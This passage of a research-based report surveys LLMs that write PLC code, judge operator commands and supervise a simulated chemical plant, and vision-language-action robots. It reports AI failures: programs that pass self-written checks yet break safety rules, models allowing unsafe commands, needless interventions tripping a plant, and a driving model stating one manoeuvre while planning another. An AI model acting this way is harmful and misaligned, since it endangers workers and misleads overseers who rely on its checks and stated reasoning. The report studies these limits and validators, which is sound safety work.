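| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 50.0% | 1.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 37.5% | 0% | 57.1% |

A program that never moves anything breaks few rules, so a low violation rate is not necessarily a good sign. A program can also finish the task but break a safety rule on the way, as GPT-5.5's did in 16 cases across all difficulty levels.

Before the simulation, a check tested whether each program had the required structure and used the right input and output signals. Of the 1,393 GPT-5.5 cases that passed, 520 (37.33%) still failed the task, broke a safety rule or both. This check was weaker than compilation, but compilation would not have caught all of these problems. A commercial compiler had accepted the programs in 452 cases from one of the workflows described below, and 179 of those cases (40%) had the same kinds of problem.

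Many of the failed programs never finished. Doubling the time allowed raised GPT-5.5's success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that most of them were stuck rather than slow. A stuck machine interrupts production but is often safe. The violations matter more for physical harm, and they were common on hard tasks.

These percentages do not predict accident rates. The tasks are synthetic, and nobody has compared the simulated devices with measurements from physical equipment. The simulation leaves out contact forces, so it can show a lift rising without its part but cannot show a part slipping from a weak grip. *PLCWorld* also reports no score for human engineers, whose first drafts may fail too.

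The test conditions were also hard on the LLMs. Each wrote its program in a single attempt, without a compiler or other tools, and received no feedback on how the program performed in the simulated plant. An engineer would normally run a program, see what went wrong and ask for a correction. Newer models may also do much better. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 2% of all cases and GPT-5.5 in 63%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 as its strongest model, and neither *PLCWorld* nor Chen and colleagues tested a successor.

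### Why automatic checks brought no consistent gain

Several research groups have built workflows in which an LLM writes a program, software checks it and the LLM repairs the errors. According to *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024), early LLMs trained for PLC code could write basic programs but struggled with complex logic and real hardware. LLM4PLC then added syntax checks and formal verification. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that its success rate rose from 47% to 72% in a test on manufacturing equipment. Agents4PLC divides planning, coding and verification among several LLM agents. *AutoPLC* (2024) deals with the dialects of Structured Text that PLC manufacturers use. SemaPLC, by Tu and colleagues, also runs the program with test inputs.

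*PLCWorld* tested adapted versions of all four with GPT-5.5, using one program per task.

| Method | Main check | Tasks that passed the check, out of 100 | Success in all 473 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | None | – | 61.1% |
| LLM4PLC | Formal verification of the program's plan | 1 | 57.9% |
| Agents4PLC | Formal verification of a model made from the code | 11 | 52.9% |
| AutoPLC | Compilation | 94 | 63.0% |
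| SemaPLC | Compilation and test runs | 89 | 55.4% |

No system's result differs enough from that of GPT-5.5 alone to rule out chance. The table suggests two reasons, though the benchmark does not isolate them. First, formal verification rarely finished. It ran out of time on 63 tasks in LLM4PLC and 69 in Agents4PLC, with a limit of two minutes per check or per version of the program. Second, the checks that did finish often tested too little. Compilation cannot detect an early lift, and LLM4PLC verified a plan that the final code might not follow. SemaPLC's test runs came closer to real operation, but they used inputs the LLM chose rather than a simulated plant that responded to the program.

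The 11 programs that Agents4PLC did verify succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rule. These programs may have been written for the easier tasks, so verification may not fully explain the good results.

Checks have also helped in other tests. Tu and colleagues added specification review, compilation and test runs to the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its score for correct outputs rose from 23 to 54 out of 100, but the score excluded the alarm and fault outputs, which matter most for safety. Chen and colleagues raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83% by generating five candidates, repairing compilation errors and choosing among the candidates with tests written by the same LLM. Most of the gain came from having five candidates, and choosing by test results added only 1.6 percentage points.

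The formal verification tool that Tu and colleagues used was particularly weak on timers. They applied it to 32 programs with timers, and it reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties. The gripper program also depends on a timer, so this tool would probably not have caught its error.

### When the program and its check share a mistake

A formal verification tool needs properties to check, such as "the lift never rises unless the gripper holds a part". If an LLM writes both the program and the properties, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. *PLCWorld* traces such a case in a program from Agents4PLC.

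The task was to release a workpiece onto a receiver. A sensor signal called X22 confirmed that the receiver had received the workpiece. The LLM took it to mean that the receiver was ready for one, and the error developed as follows:

1. The program was written to open the gripper only when X22 was true.
2. The LLM also wrote properties for the verification tool, and they too required X22 to be true before the gripper opened.
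3. The tool let X22 be true or false at any time, because it had no model of the plant. Under that assumption the program satisfied the properties, so it passed.
4. In the simulated plant, X22 could become true only after the gripper had released the workpiece. The program waited for X22, and X22 could not change until the program acted.

The gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three conditions tested. The verification tool's result was correct, because the program did satisfy the properties it was checked against, but those were the wrong properties to check.

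This mistake was safe because the machine stopped, but the same mechanism could hide a dangerous one. Suppose an LLM reads a signal meaning "gripper closed" as "part held". A gripper can close fully without catching anything, so the lift could rise empty, and the program would still satisfy a property based on the same misreading.

*PLCWorld* gives one example and does not measure how often this happens. Chen and colleagues measured a related problem in a small trial. LLMs wrote 138 sets of tests that ran reliably on a correct reference program, but the program passed only 75 of them. The other 63 each contained at least one wrong expectation. Many of these would only reject good code, but a program with the same mistake would pass.

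Tests written separately by the same LLM are therefore only weakly independent of the program, like a backup controller with the same weights as the main one. Safety properties that an engineer writes from the machine's documentation provide a better check, as does a plant simulation that someone else built.

### Use on real machines

LLMs may misread signals because the usual project files leave out much of what an engineer can see on the factory floor. Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, built an assistant that writes programs for a small physical plant that sorts metal discs by colour. They gave it the list of inputs and outputs, the signal names and existing code, but they also had to explain where the disc magazines were, what the sensor signals meant and in which order the pushers stood along the conveyor.

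Kersting and Benndorf's assistant cannot load a program into the PLC until an engineer confirms it. This prevents an unreviewed program from reaching the machine by accident, but it helps only if the engineer notices the error. In their example dialogue, the engineer loads the program right after it compiles, without simulating it first. That may be acceptable on a machine that pushes small discs, but successful compilation would be a poor reason to approve a program for a press. Kersting and Benndorf say that testing with real hardware or an expert review is needed to show that a program works correctly, and they have not yet done a quantitative evaluation.

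Industrial use has begun. Tu and colleagues, who include staff of the robot manufacturer KUKA and the appliance company Midea, built SemaPLC into KUKA's engineering software. They report that it cut PLC development time by an average of 45% in internal projects, but they do not describe how they measured this or how many faults appeared in operation.

Tu and colleagues also quote an engineer whose team wrote all the PLC programs for an urgent customer order in one day: "We can now use the code on site after the holiday." The account is evidence of faster programming, but the engineer gave it before the code had run on the customer's machines. Tu and colleagues still require tests at each plant and engineer-led commissioning before a program enters service.

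## What goes wrong when a language model supervises a running plant?

Engineers can test an LLM-written program before the machine starts. When an LLM supervises a running plant, however, the safety of its commands depends on the machine's state at that moment. An LLM that lacks this information can approve a dangerous command even if its reasoning is sound.

### The same command in two machine states

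Suppose a factory lets operators control a machine by typing requests to an LLM, and one of them asks for a speed of 100 RPM. A light curtain protects people from the moving parts by shining beams of light across an opening and detecting when something interrupts them. The interlock permits this speed when the beams are clear but requires a speed of zero when a hand interrupts them, even though the operator's command is the same.

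Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) prove in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* that no model can reliably judge a command from its text alone if the command's safety depends on the state of the plant. For example, a command may be safe when a light curtain is clear but unsafe when it is interrupted. A judge that sees only the text gives the same answer in both states, so it is wrong in one of them.

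1. If f always gives the same answer to the same text, it gives that answer in both states and is wrong in one of them.
2. If f answers at random and allows the command with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and right in s₂ with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2.

A larger model or better training would not change this, because the proof holds regardless of how f works. Adding the interlock rules to the prompt does not help either, since the rules are the same in both states. The proof covers only judges that must answer "allow" or "deny". A model could instead request the state of the light curtain before it decides.

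Taukoor and colleagues then tested four open-weight LLMs, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, on 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. For example, a model should allow "switch the heater on" at 40°C and deny it at 92°C. They took the filling station's rules from a real PLC program and wrote the others themselves. The test also included 20 other cases, for a total of 50, of which 33 were unsafe. Each model judged each case five times, and its most frequent answer counted. A model solved a pair only if it got both states right.

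Given only the text, without machine state, Mistral 7B allowed every command and Mistral Small 24B denied every command. The larger model was right in 66% of cases and the smaller one in 34% only because two thirds of the cases were unsafe. Neither solved any pairs, and the other two models solved a total of three across the trials with and without rules, because their answers to identical prompts varied randomly.

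The next table shows the results for models given both the rules and the machine state. The last two columns are derived from the accuracy and denial rates that Taukoor and colleagues report.

| Model | Pairs solved, out of 15 | Unsafe commands allowed, out of 33 | Safe commands denied, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 20 | 2 |
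| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Including the machine state in the prompt therefore made correct answers possible but did not guarantee them. Llama 3.1 8B would have been useless as a judge because it denied nearly everything. Mistral 7B solved more pairs but would have been far more dangerous, since it allowed 20 unsafe commands even though its prompt contained all the necessary information.

These are small models, and 15 pairs are too few to estimate how reliable any of them is. The state values were also complete, correct and current, which made the test easier than supervising a real plant. In the heater experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, the temperatures changed while the LLM was still working. A light curtain's signal can change much faster, so a hand could enter the machine after the LLM approves a start but before the motor starts. The interlock in the PLC therefore has to remain active.

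A simple program that applied the interlock rules judged all 50 cases correctly, which shows that the LLM's judgement was unnecessary once the rules and state were available. The same rules had defined the correct answers, so the result does not show that they would keep a real machine safe. Taukoor and colleagues recommend that the LLM only translate the request, and that a separate check that uses trusted sensor values then allow or deny it. They note that the voice-controlled coating machine of Hofmann and colleagues has no such check between the LLM and the controller.

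### What a text filter can catch

Some dangerous commands can be recognised without knowing the machine's current state. If a pump's maximum speed is 100%, a request for 150% is always wrong. Giving the models the permitted ranges, without state data, helped with such commands. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 out-of-range commands when it saw only the command text, and 32 when it also received the ranges. Mistral Small 24B denied all 35 both times, but it no longer denied 31 of 49 harmless commands once it had the ranges.

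General-purpose content filters did worse. Taukoor and colleagues tried two on 28 commands that a hidden machine state made dangerous. Llama Guard 3 flagged none. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of the 49 harmless commands, and it lacked the machine state needed to determine which of the 28 were dangerous at that moment.

In one test, Mistral 7B translated requests into controller actions. Instructing it to refuse unsafe requests reduced the number of out-of-range commands it translated from 30 to 7, but reduced the number of translated requests to bypass a protection only from 83 to 66. All ten commands that claimed an unverified approval still produced an action. The test did not execute these actions, so it does not show how many a real controller would have rejected.

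### A favourable test in a simulated chemical plant

LLMs did much better in a test that gave them detailed information about the plant. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) put an LLM in charge of a simulated chemical plant when conditions became abnormal, which is normally the job of control-room operators.

The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation for testing control methods, based on a real industrial process. Several feeds react in a reactor, and other equipment separates the product and recycles unused material. The simulation has 41 measurements and 12 variables that the controllers can adjust, such as valve positions. Its interlocks shut down (or "trip") the plant if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, its temperature reaches 175°C, or any of three vessels becomes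 too full or too empty.

Conventional feedback loops control the plant in normal conditions. The LLM works above them as follows:

1. A new alarm or a check every two hours starts the LLM.
2. Conventional software summarises the measurements, including the distance to each safety limit and the time until the plant would reach it.
3. The LLM can try out an action in a simulator of the plant. This simulator does not include the actual disturbance, which the LLM has to work out from the measurements.
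4. The LLM returns a diagnosis from a list of twelve and proposes one action.
5. A validator, which is conventional software, accepts or rejects the proposal. If it rejects the proposal, the LLM can revise it once.
6. An accepted action takes effect after three simulated minutes.

The LLM can change nine setpoints, switch on two sets of prepared control loops, start one of four prepared procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down. One set of loops corrects the mix of reactants, and the other reduces production when the plant approaches a limit. The LLM cannot move a valve directly.

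The validator checks whether the action is on this list and whether its size and timing are within fixed limits. For setpoint changes and new control loops, it also simulates the next six hours with and without the action. It rejects the action if the action would cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid, bring a trip forward by more than six minutes, or leave too little margin in pressure or temperature.

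Because of the simulator in step 3, the LLM also doesn't have to calculate the physics itself, which older models did badly. In the study by Vyas and Mercangöz, an LLM gave two heaters equal power although one was already hotter. Its prediction of a heater's temperature 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high. On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5's average error from the target temperature was about 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller.

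### Results against simpler controllers

Alhazmi tested each controller in 13 scenarios, running each scenario three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs per controller. A run succeeded if the plant operated for 48 simulated hours without a trip or a shutdown. In five scenarios, basic control was enough on its own. In another five, the plant always tripped under basic control alone. The last three required a change in the product that basic control could not follow.

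| Controller | Successful runs, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 |
| Basic control with both sets of prepared loops always on | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |

The study's primary model, Claude Sonnet 5 with high reasoning effort, prevented all 15 trips that occurred under basic control. This is good evidence that an LLM can choose useful actions for a complicated simulated plant without special training. It's weaker evidence that the plant needed an LLM, because a fixed table of rules also prevented all 15. Those rules included reducing production when the pressure becomes critical and switching on the prepared loops when an alarm persists.

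The LLM was better at explaining the problem. It identified the cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rule table identified it in two. A correct explanation could help an operator decide what to repair. But the scoring was generous, because a run counted as correct if any diagnosis made during it was right. Alhazmi reports that the final diagnoses were less accurate.

The LLM also ran the plant more cautiously than the conventional controller did with all its loops switched on. In the dangerous scenarios, it kept the flow of one reactant about 19% lower. Peak pressure was only slightly lower, at 2,774 kilopascals compared with 2,797, so the plant produced less for a small gain in pressure margin.

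An LLM can miss a problem even when its prompt contains every number needed to find it. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the plant had to reduce the share of one component in the product from 54% to 40%. The summary in the prompt contained both the target and the measured value, but the LLM took no action in any of the three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference between the two values to the summary, the LLM corrected the product in all three runs and reduced the error to 0.2 points.

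### What removing the validator showed

Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs of the primary model without the six-hour simulation check, and then without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 runs both times. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions came from the model, not from a validator blocking bad ones.

That conclusion is reasonable for this model and these scenarios, but the experiment removed checks that had rarely acted. In the original 39 runs, the simulation check never rejected an action, and the fixed limits stopped only three proposals, all at a limit or slightly beyond it. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens without these checks when a model proposes something seriously wrong. GLM-5.2 would have been a more demanding test, since the validator rejected 27 of its proposals, but Alhazmi did not run it without the validator.

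Two other protections stayed in place throughout. The model could choose only from the list of permitted actions, and it could try them in the simulator first.

### Three trips that the validator did not prevent

Across the four LLM configurations, three of 156 runs ended in a trip. Each began with a different mistake.

While a plant was producing more than usual, Claude Sonnet 5 with low reasoning effort mistook an imbalance in the mix of reactants for a sticking valve. It switched on the control loops that reduce production near a limit and repeatedly adjusted setpoints, but the imbalance remained. The stripper, a vessel that removes leftover reactants from the product, filled up and triggered an automatic shutdown after 11.6 hours. With high reasoning effort, the same model found the imbalance, switched on the control loops that correct it and reduced production in stages. One run at each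 effort level is too few to show how much more reliable high effort is.

GLM-5.2 intervened needlessly in a plant whose feed composition was varying at random. Basic control could handle the variation, the reactor pressure was normal and nothing was approaching a limit. But the model diagnosed several simultaneous faults, switched on both sets of loops, cut production and moved setpoints. These changes drained the stripper, and the plant tripped after 16.5 hours.

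GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a problem with the reactant mix and switched on the right loops. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened. The setpoint changes that followed overfilled the stripper.

The validator checked one action at a time and accepted every action that took effect in these runs. But the two GLM-5.2 trips developed through a series of actions, each acceptable by itself. Suppose a vessel is 50% full and three setpoint changes will each lower its final level by 15 percentage points. The predicted levels are 35%, 20% and 5%, so none of the changes is predicted to cause a trip at 0%. If an unknown disturbance lowers the level by another 10 points, the vessel runs empty. Alhazmi's simulator could likewise predict that a harmful action was safe, because it did not know the true disturbance.

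The validator's rules may have contributed too. They required a minimum margin for pressure and temperature, but for vessel levels they rejected an action only if it was predicted to cause a trip. All three trips came from the stripper's level. Alhazmi suggests checking how the plant develops over a series of actions. A level margin would be simpler to add, though nobody has tested whether it would have prevented these trips.

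The LLM often acted needlessly, though this rarely caused harm. In 60 runs across the four configurations, the right decision was to leave the plant alone. The LLM made at least one change in 42 of them, and only one of those 42 ended in a trip. Needless changes could do more harm in a plant with less room for error.

### How far the simulation result reaches

A trip is usually a protective shutdown, not an accident, so none of the three simulated failures involved an explosion or chemical release. Shutdowns still matter for safety because, as Alhazmi points out, chemical plant incidents are concentrated during start-ups and shutdowns.

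The scenarios also left out some of the hardest problems. They contained no faulty sensors or actuators, so the LLM never had to recognise a false reading like the one that activated MCAS. Alhazmi chose dangerous scenarios in which the conventional controller with the prepared loops always kept the plant running, so the LLM always had a suitable remedy available, which may not be the case in a real emergency.

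Nobody has repeated the test on a physical plant or compared the LLM with human operators. The simulation also used a fixed three-minute delay instead of the LLM's actual response time. Alhazmi, the sole author, works for the chemical company SABIC and declares no competing interests. The code and scenarios are public, so other researchers can check the results.

### A correct diagnosis can lead to a wrong action

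An operator who receives a correct diagnosis may trust the recommendation that comes with it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from LLMs, evaluates the diagnosis and the recommendation separately. In its example, an LLM correctly finds that a reactor is losing cooling, but the action it recommends relies on a suspect flow measurement or comes too late. An LLM that cannot identify the fault may still respond correctly by asking an operator to check a sensor.

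ADMITBench tests whether a proposed action is admissible, meaning that the evidence supports it, the LLM has the authority to take it, plant procedures permit it and its predicted physical effects are acceptable. The LLM's authority can range from giving advice to proposing actions for human approval to acting within fixed limits. In one distillation-column case, the LLM must refer the decision to someone else because it lacks the authority to act.

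An action that fails any of the essential checks gets no overall score. A plain weighted average would hide such failures. ADMITBench's weights are 0.15 for evidence, 0.15 for understanding the hazard, 0.20 for permission, 0.30 for physical consequences and 0.20 for usefulness. An action with full marks everywhere except a zero for physical consequences would score:

0.15 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 = 0.70

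That looks like a fairly good result for an action that might overheat a reactor.

Misra and colleagues report no LLM results, so ADMITBench does not show how often correct diagnoses lead to bad actions. It also checks only the rules that engineers have written down, as formal verification does.

GLM-5.2's abandoned diagnosis shows why the separation is useful. Alhazmi's scoring counts that run as a correct diagnosis because GLM-5.2 named the right cause at one point, even though its later actions tripped the plant.

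*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tests only how well LLMs choose a response to a fault, because monitoring software identified the fault for them. The LLMs had to bring a simulated mixing unit or reactor back to acceptable operation. A validator simulated each proposed action with the fault included and returned an explanation if the action failed.

| Test | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
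|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, all runs | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Mixing unit, weakened main pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Reactor, all runs | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the equipment the plan required, but it often also switched on the main pump. Of its 184 commands to switch something on, 71 were wrong. The model made these errors despite having the diagnosis and a list of the right equipment.

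Repeated attempts fixed some mistakes but not others. When the cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run but always found safe setpoints. With the same fault, GPT-4o-mini never found them if its first proposal failed. A conventional fallback took over after five failed corrections, so these failures did not cause accidents in the simulation. The validator worked as intended, but the LLM contributed nothing useful in those runs.

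Both models are small and several generations old, and newer ones may avoid these errors. The validator has a more lasting limitation. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can test an action only against faults that engineers have already modelled.

### Learned controllers in operating plants

Learned controllers already run parts of real plants, but the best-documented ones are not LLMs. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error which actions earn a higher score. Its controller takes in sensor values and sets valves. It doesn't process language, so it cannot misunderstand an operator's instructions, but it can still perform badly in conditions that its training did not cover.

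One such controller operates a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, according to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reports that an early field test lasted 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the controller after a test of almost a year.

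Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a stage in which operators first entered the controller's proposed values by hand, before it controlled the plant directly. This gave them a chance to notice a strange value before it reached a valve. The controller also has a narrow task, which is to operate two valves.

Yokogawa announced a later, larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia on 29 October 2025. Several learned controllers jointly run the process that removes acid gases from natural gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained them in a simulator and then connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Petroleum Australia's *Yokogawa implements AI agents at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* reports initial savings of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the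 liquid that absorbs the acid gases.

Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that Yokogawa also says its controllers can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Testing that claim would require records of unusual disturbances, including how often operators or safety systems had to step in, not just figures for savings and hours of operation.

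These accounts describe no accident at either plant, and the LLM failures in the studies above all happened in tests. This is limited reassurance, because most of the information about the two plants comes from Yokogawa, which has little commercial reason to publicise faults. A controller for two valves is also weak evidence of how an LLM would supervise a whole plant.

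## How do models that turn camera images into movement misread a scene?

In the simulated chemical plant, the LLM received a summary of labelled measurements, but a robot arm or a car has to work from unlabelled camera images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns these images directly into movement, so the machine may act on a misreading before anyone can notice it.

### From pixels and words to movement

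Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey, describe three components that modern VLAs share. Suppose a robot arm has to put a red block in a bowl:

1. A visual encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into an embedding. Its developers have usually trained it on captioned images, so that the embedding of a red block relates to the words "red block".
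2. A language backbone, which is an LLM, combines these embeddings with the instruction and often with the arm's measured joint positions.
3. An action decoder turns the result into movement. Some decoders produce the movement as tokens, one after another. Others calculate all its values together or refine random noise into a movement.

The robot carries out the movement, takes new images and repeats the process. This can be much faster than waiting for an LLM's written reply. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) measured 19 to 59 ms per calculation for six models.

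A driving VLA works in a similar way, but it outputs a path, which is a list of positions the car should reach at fixed intervals. Many driving models first write a few words of reasoning, such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead", and then produce the path.

Most VLAs learn from demonstrations by behaviour cloning. A model trained with one fixed camera learns to match a block's position in the image to an arm movement. If someone bumps the camera, the block appears elsewhere in the image although it hasn't moved. If one pixel covers 1 mm of the table and the bump shifts the image by 60 pixels, a model that still relies on the old camera position may close the gripper 6 cm beside the block. A second camera on the arm's wrist can help correct the error as the gripper approaches.

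### Where errors enter

An error can arise at several points between the image and the movement:

- **Missed or invented object:** A car's model may overlook a cyclist, or hallucinate a pedestrian and brake for nobody.
- **Wrong meaning:** An arm's model may register a closed drawer but treat it as open, and push an object against its front.
- **Wrong movement:** The model may describe the scene correctly and still choose a dangerous path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, added a cyclist to a driving scene. One model wrote that the car should slow down but planned a path on which it sped up.

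The vision-language-action model (VLA) controlling a robot arm often writes no description of the scene, so an engineer may see only that the gripper missed. Engineers can learn a little more from driving models that write out their reasoning. Foutter and colleagues used the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge a research model's output on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. After training that rewarded only accurate paths, the model's description matched the image in 52% of cases, and its path matched the stated manoeuvre in 74%. Training that also rewarded consistency raised these figures to 69% and 83%.

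Both kinds of mismatch were therefore common, though Gemini's judgements are imperfect. When judging whether descriptions fitted the image, it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 78 of 90 cases. The figures also count missed and invented objects together, so they are not a hallucination rate.

### Changed conditions in simulation

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one condition at a time in these tasks and measured how often ten models still completed them. Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with six newer models. The table shows success rates for three of the older models and two of the newer ones.

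| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different starting position of the arm | Instruction reworded | Light changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | Fei and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 86.0% | 96.8% | Wang and colleagues |
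| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 83.9% | 94.9% | Wang and colleagues |

The six newer models averaged 95% success under changed light, but only 58% with a moved camera and 60% when the arm started in a different position. Moving the camera or arm changes which movement is right for a given image, while changing the light alters colours and shadows but leaves objects in the same part of the image.

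Rewording instructions caused more trouble in a separate test by Wang and colleagues. Models that had scored almost equally on the original wording had success rates ranging from 51 to 82% on the paraphrased versions. High scores under normal conditions are therefore a poor guide to which model will cope best with changes.

Training can remove much of a model's sensitivity to camera position. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, hid the wrist camera and trained the model π0.5 with one fixed view. Its success rate fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when they moved the camera. They then trained the model on pairs of images that showed the same moment from different positions, and rewarded it for choosing the same movement for both. After this training, it succeeded in 87.2% of runs with a moved camera.

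That remedy works only for changes the developers anticipate. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models handle faults in the robot's own equipment, such as bumped cameras, worn gripper pads and wrong calibration. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on visual changes did better than the original when the camera had moved (79% against 59%), but not when the calibration between camera and arm was wrong (66% against 67%).

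A calibration error leaves the image unchanged but rotates the direction of every commanded movement. If the alignment is off by 10°, a 30 cm reach ends about 5 cm to the side. A model that commands small relative steps can repeat the error at each step. X-VLA outputs the position that the gripper should reach, and it succeeded 96.8% of the time with the error, compared with 97.6% normally. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining distance.

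Average success in *LIBERO-RIG* fell only slightly, from 93.2% to 91.4%, at the mildest of five fault levels, but dropped to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The highest level included a camera turned by 25°, which an operator might notice before starting the robot.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added faults that occur while the robot works, including hidden parts of the image and delayed commands. Seven models succeeded in 79 to 97% of normal runs and in 40 to 63% of disturbed ones. Under motion blur, the model π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate at the mild level, 36% at the medium level and 0.5% at the strongest.

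The two benchmarks gave conflicting results for errors in the robot's reported position. Cui and colleagues found that errors in the arm's reported position did no harm, apparently because the models located the arm by camera. In *LIBERO-MOR*, errors in the gripper's reported position cut average success to 39% of its normal level. Both tests included OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models does not fully explain the difference. The size of the errors and the connection between model and simulator may also contribute. An engineer would have to test this fault on the robot in question.

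### Memorised positions and ignored instructions

A model can also score well for the wrong reason. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) hid the target object partly or completely from the cameras, and six models still succeeded in 81 to 93% of runs, probably because the object stood where it had in training. When a different object took that place, the models often failed.

They also had trouble when the usual sequence of movements no longer worked, such as when a container was closed and the arm had to open it first. The success rate in such tasks fell to between 37% and 46%. An arm that repeats a memorised movement may look reliable until something unexpected, such as a worker's hand, is in its path.

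Fei and colleagues also found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when they deleted the instruction. When they changed what the instruction asked for, such as picking up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the success rate dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

Yet wording still affects the same model. In *LIBERO-MOR*, its success fell below 1% of the normal rate when the instruction contained distracting extra content, even in the mildest version. AVA-VLA failed almost as completely, while the other five models kept 60 to 73% of their normal success. A model that tolerates one kind of rewording may therefore fail under another, even when no one is trying to mislead it.

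### Tests on physical robots

Physical tests are much smaller, but several used the same model, π0.5. *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested it with a coloured, flashing light and with similar objects beside the target. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) tested it under green light in the workspace, and *MambaAct* (2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

| Task | Normal conditions | Changed conditions | Source |
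|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cucumber | 9 of 10 | Flashing light: 7 of 10; carrot beside it: 4 of 10 | *Ego Guidance* |
| Handing over a flower | 9 of 10 | Flashing light: 5 of 10; more flowers beside it: 3 of 10 | *Ego Guidance* |
| Grasping objects | 75% | Green light: 50% of 20 grasps | *Drop-Then-Recovery* |
| Pouring nuts | 100% | 86.5% | *MambaAct* |
| Placing tubes | 100% | 76.9% | *MambaAct* |

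Lighting reduced performance more here than the same model's simulated score of 97% would lead one to expect, although flashing and green lights are harsher than most factory lighting. The *MambaAct* results are more encouraging, and that project's own model scored higher still, at 95.2% and 82.7% in unfamiliar conditions.

Huang and colleagues also tested their camera training on a physical robot. It raised the success rate from 53.3% to 74.4% when the camera was in a position not included in the training data, but the robot still failed about a quarter of the time.

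Chance strongly affects the results of tests with ten runs. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) measured this effect by pairing 80 simulated household runs with 80 otherwise identical runs under changed conditions. When the camera was turned moderately, 21 successes became failures and six failures became successes. When it was turned slightly, four runs changed in each direction. The fall from nine successes to seven under flashing light could therefore be chance, but a fall from nine to three is much less likely to be.

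These percentages don't measure danger, because a failed run that leaves a block on the table gets the same score as one that drives the gripper into it. Wang and colleagues warn that their results don't account for how severe collisions are or how close the robot is to people, and should not be used to justify running a physical robot unsupervised.

### Injuries and learned robots

Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* quotes David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics on a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022. The child had not moved his hand away before the robot made its move. The case is weak evidence about vision-language-action models (VLAs) because the article does not say what kind of software controlled the arm, and a conventional program that moves chess pieces without checking for hands could cause the same injury.

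Sathishkumar Balasubramanian of the software company Siemens EDA says in the same article that most of the robots he sees are still prototypes. Few people work beside prototypes, so a low injury count would not yet show that such robots are safe. Official crash records provide more evidence about driverless cars, which carry passengers on public roads.

### Does a car's written reasoning control its path?

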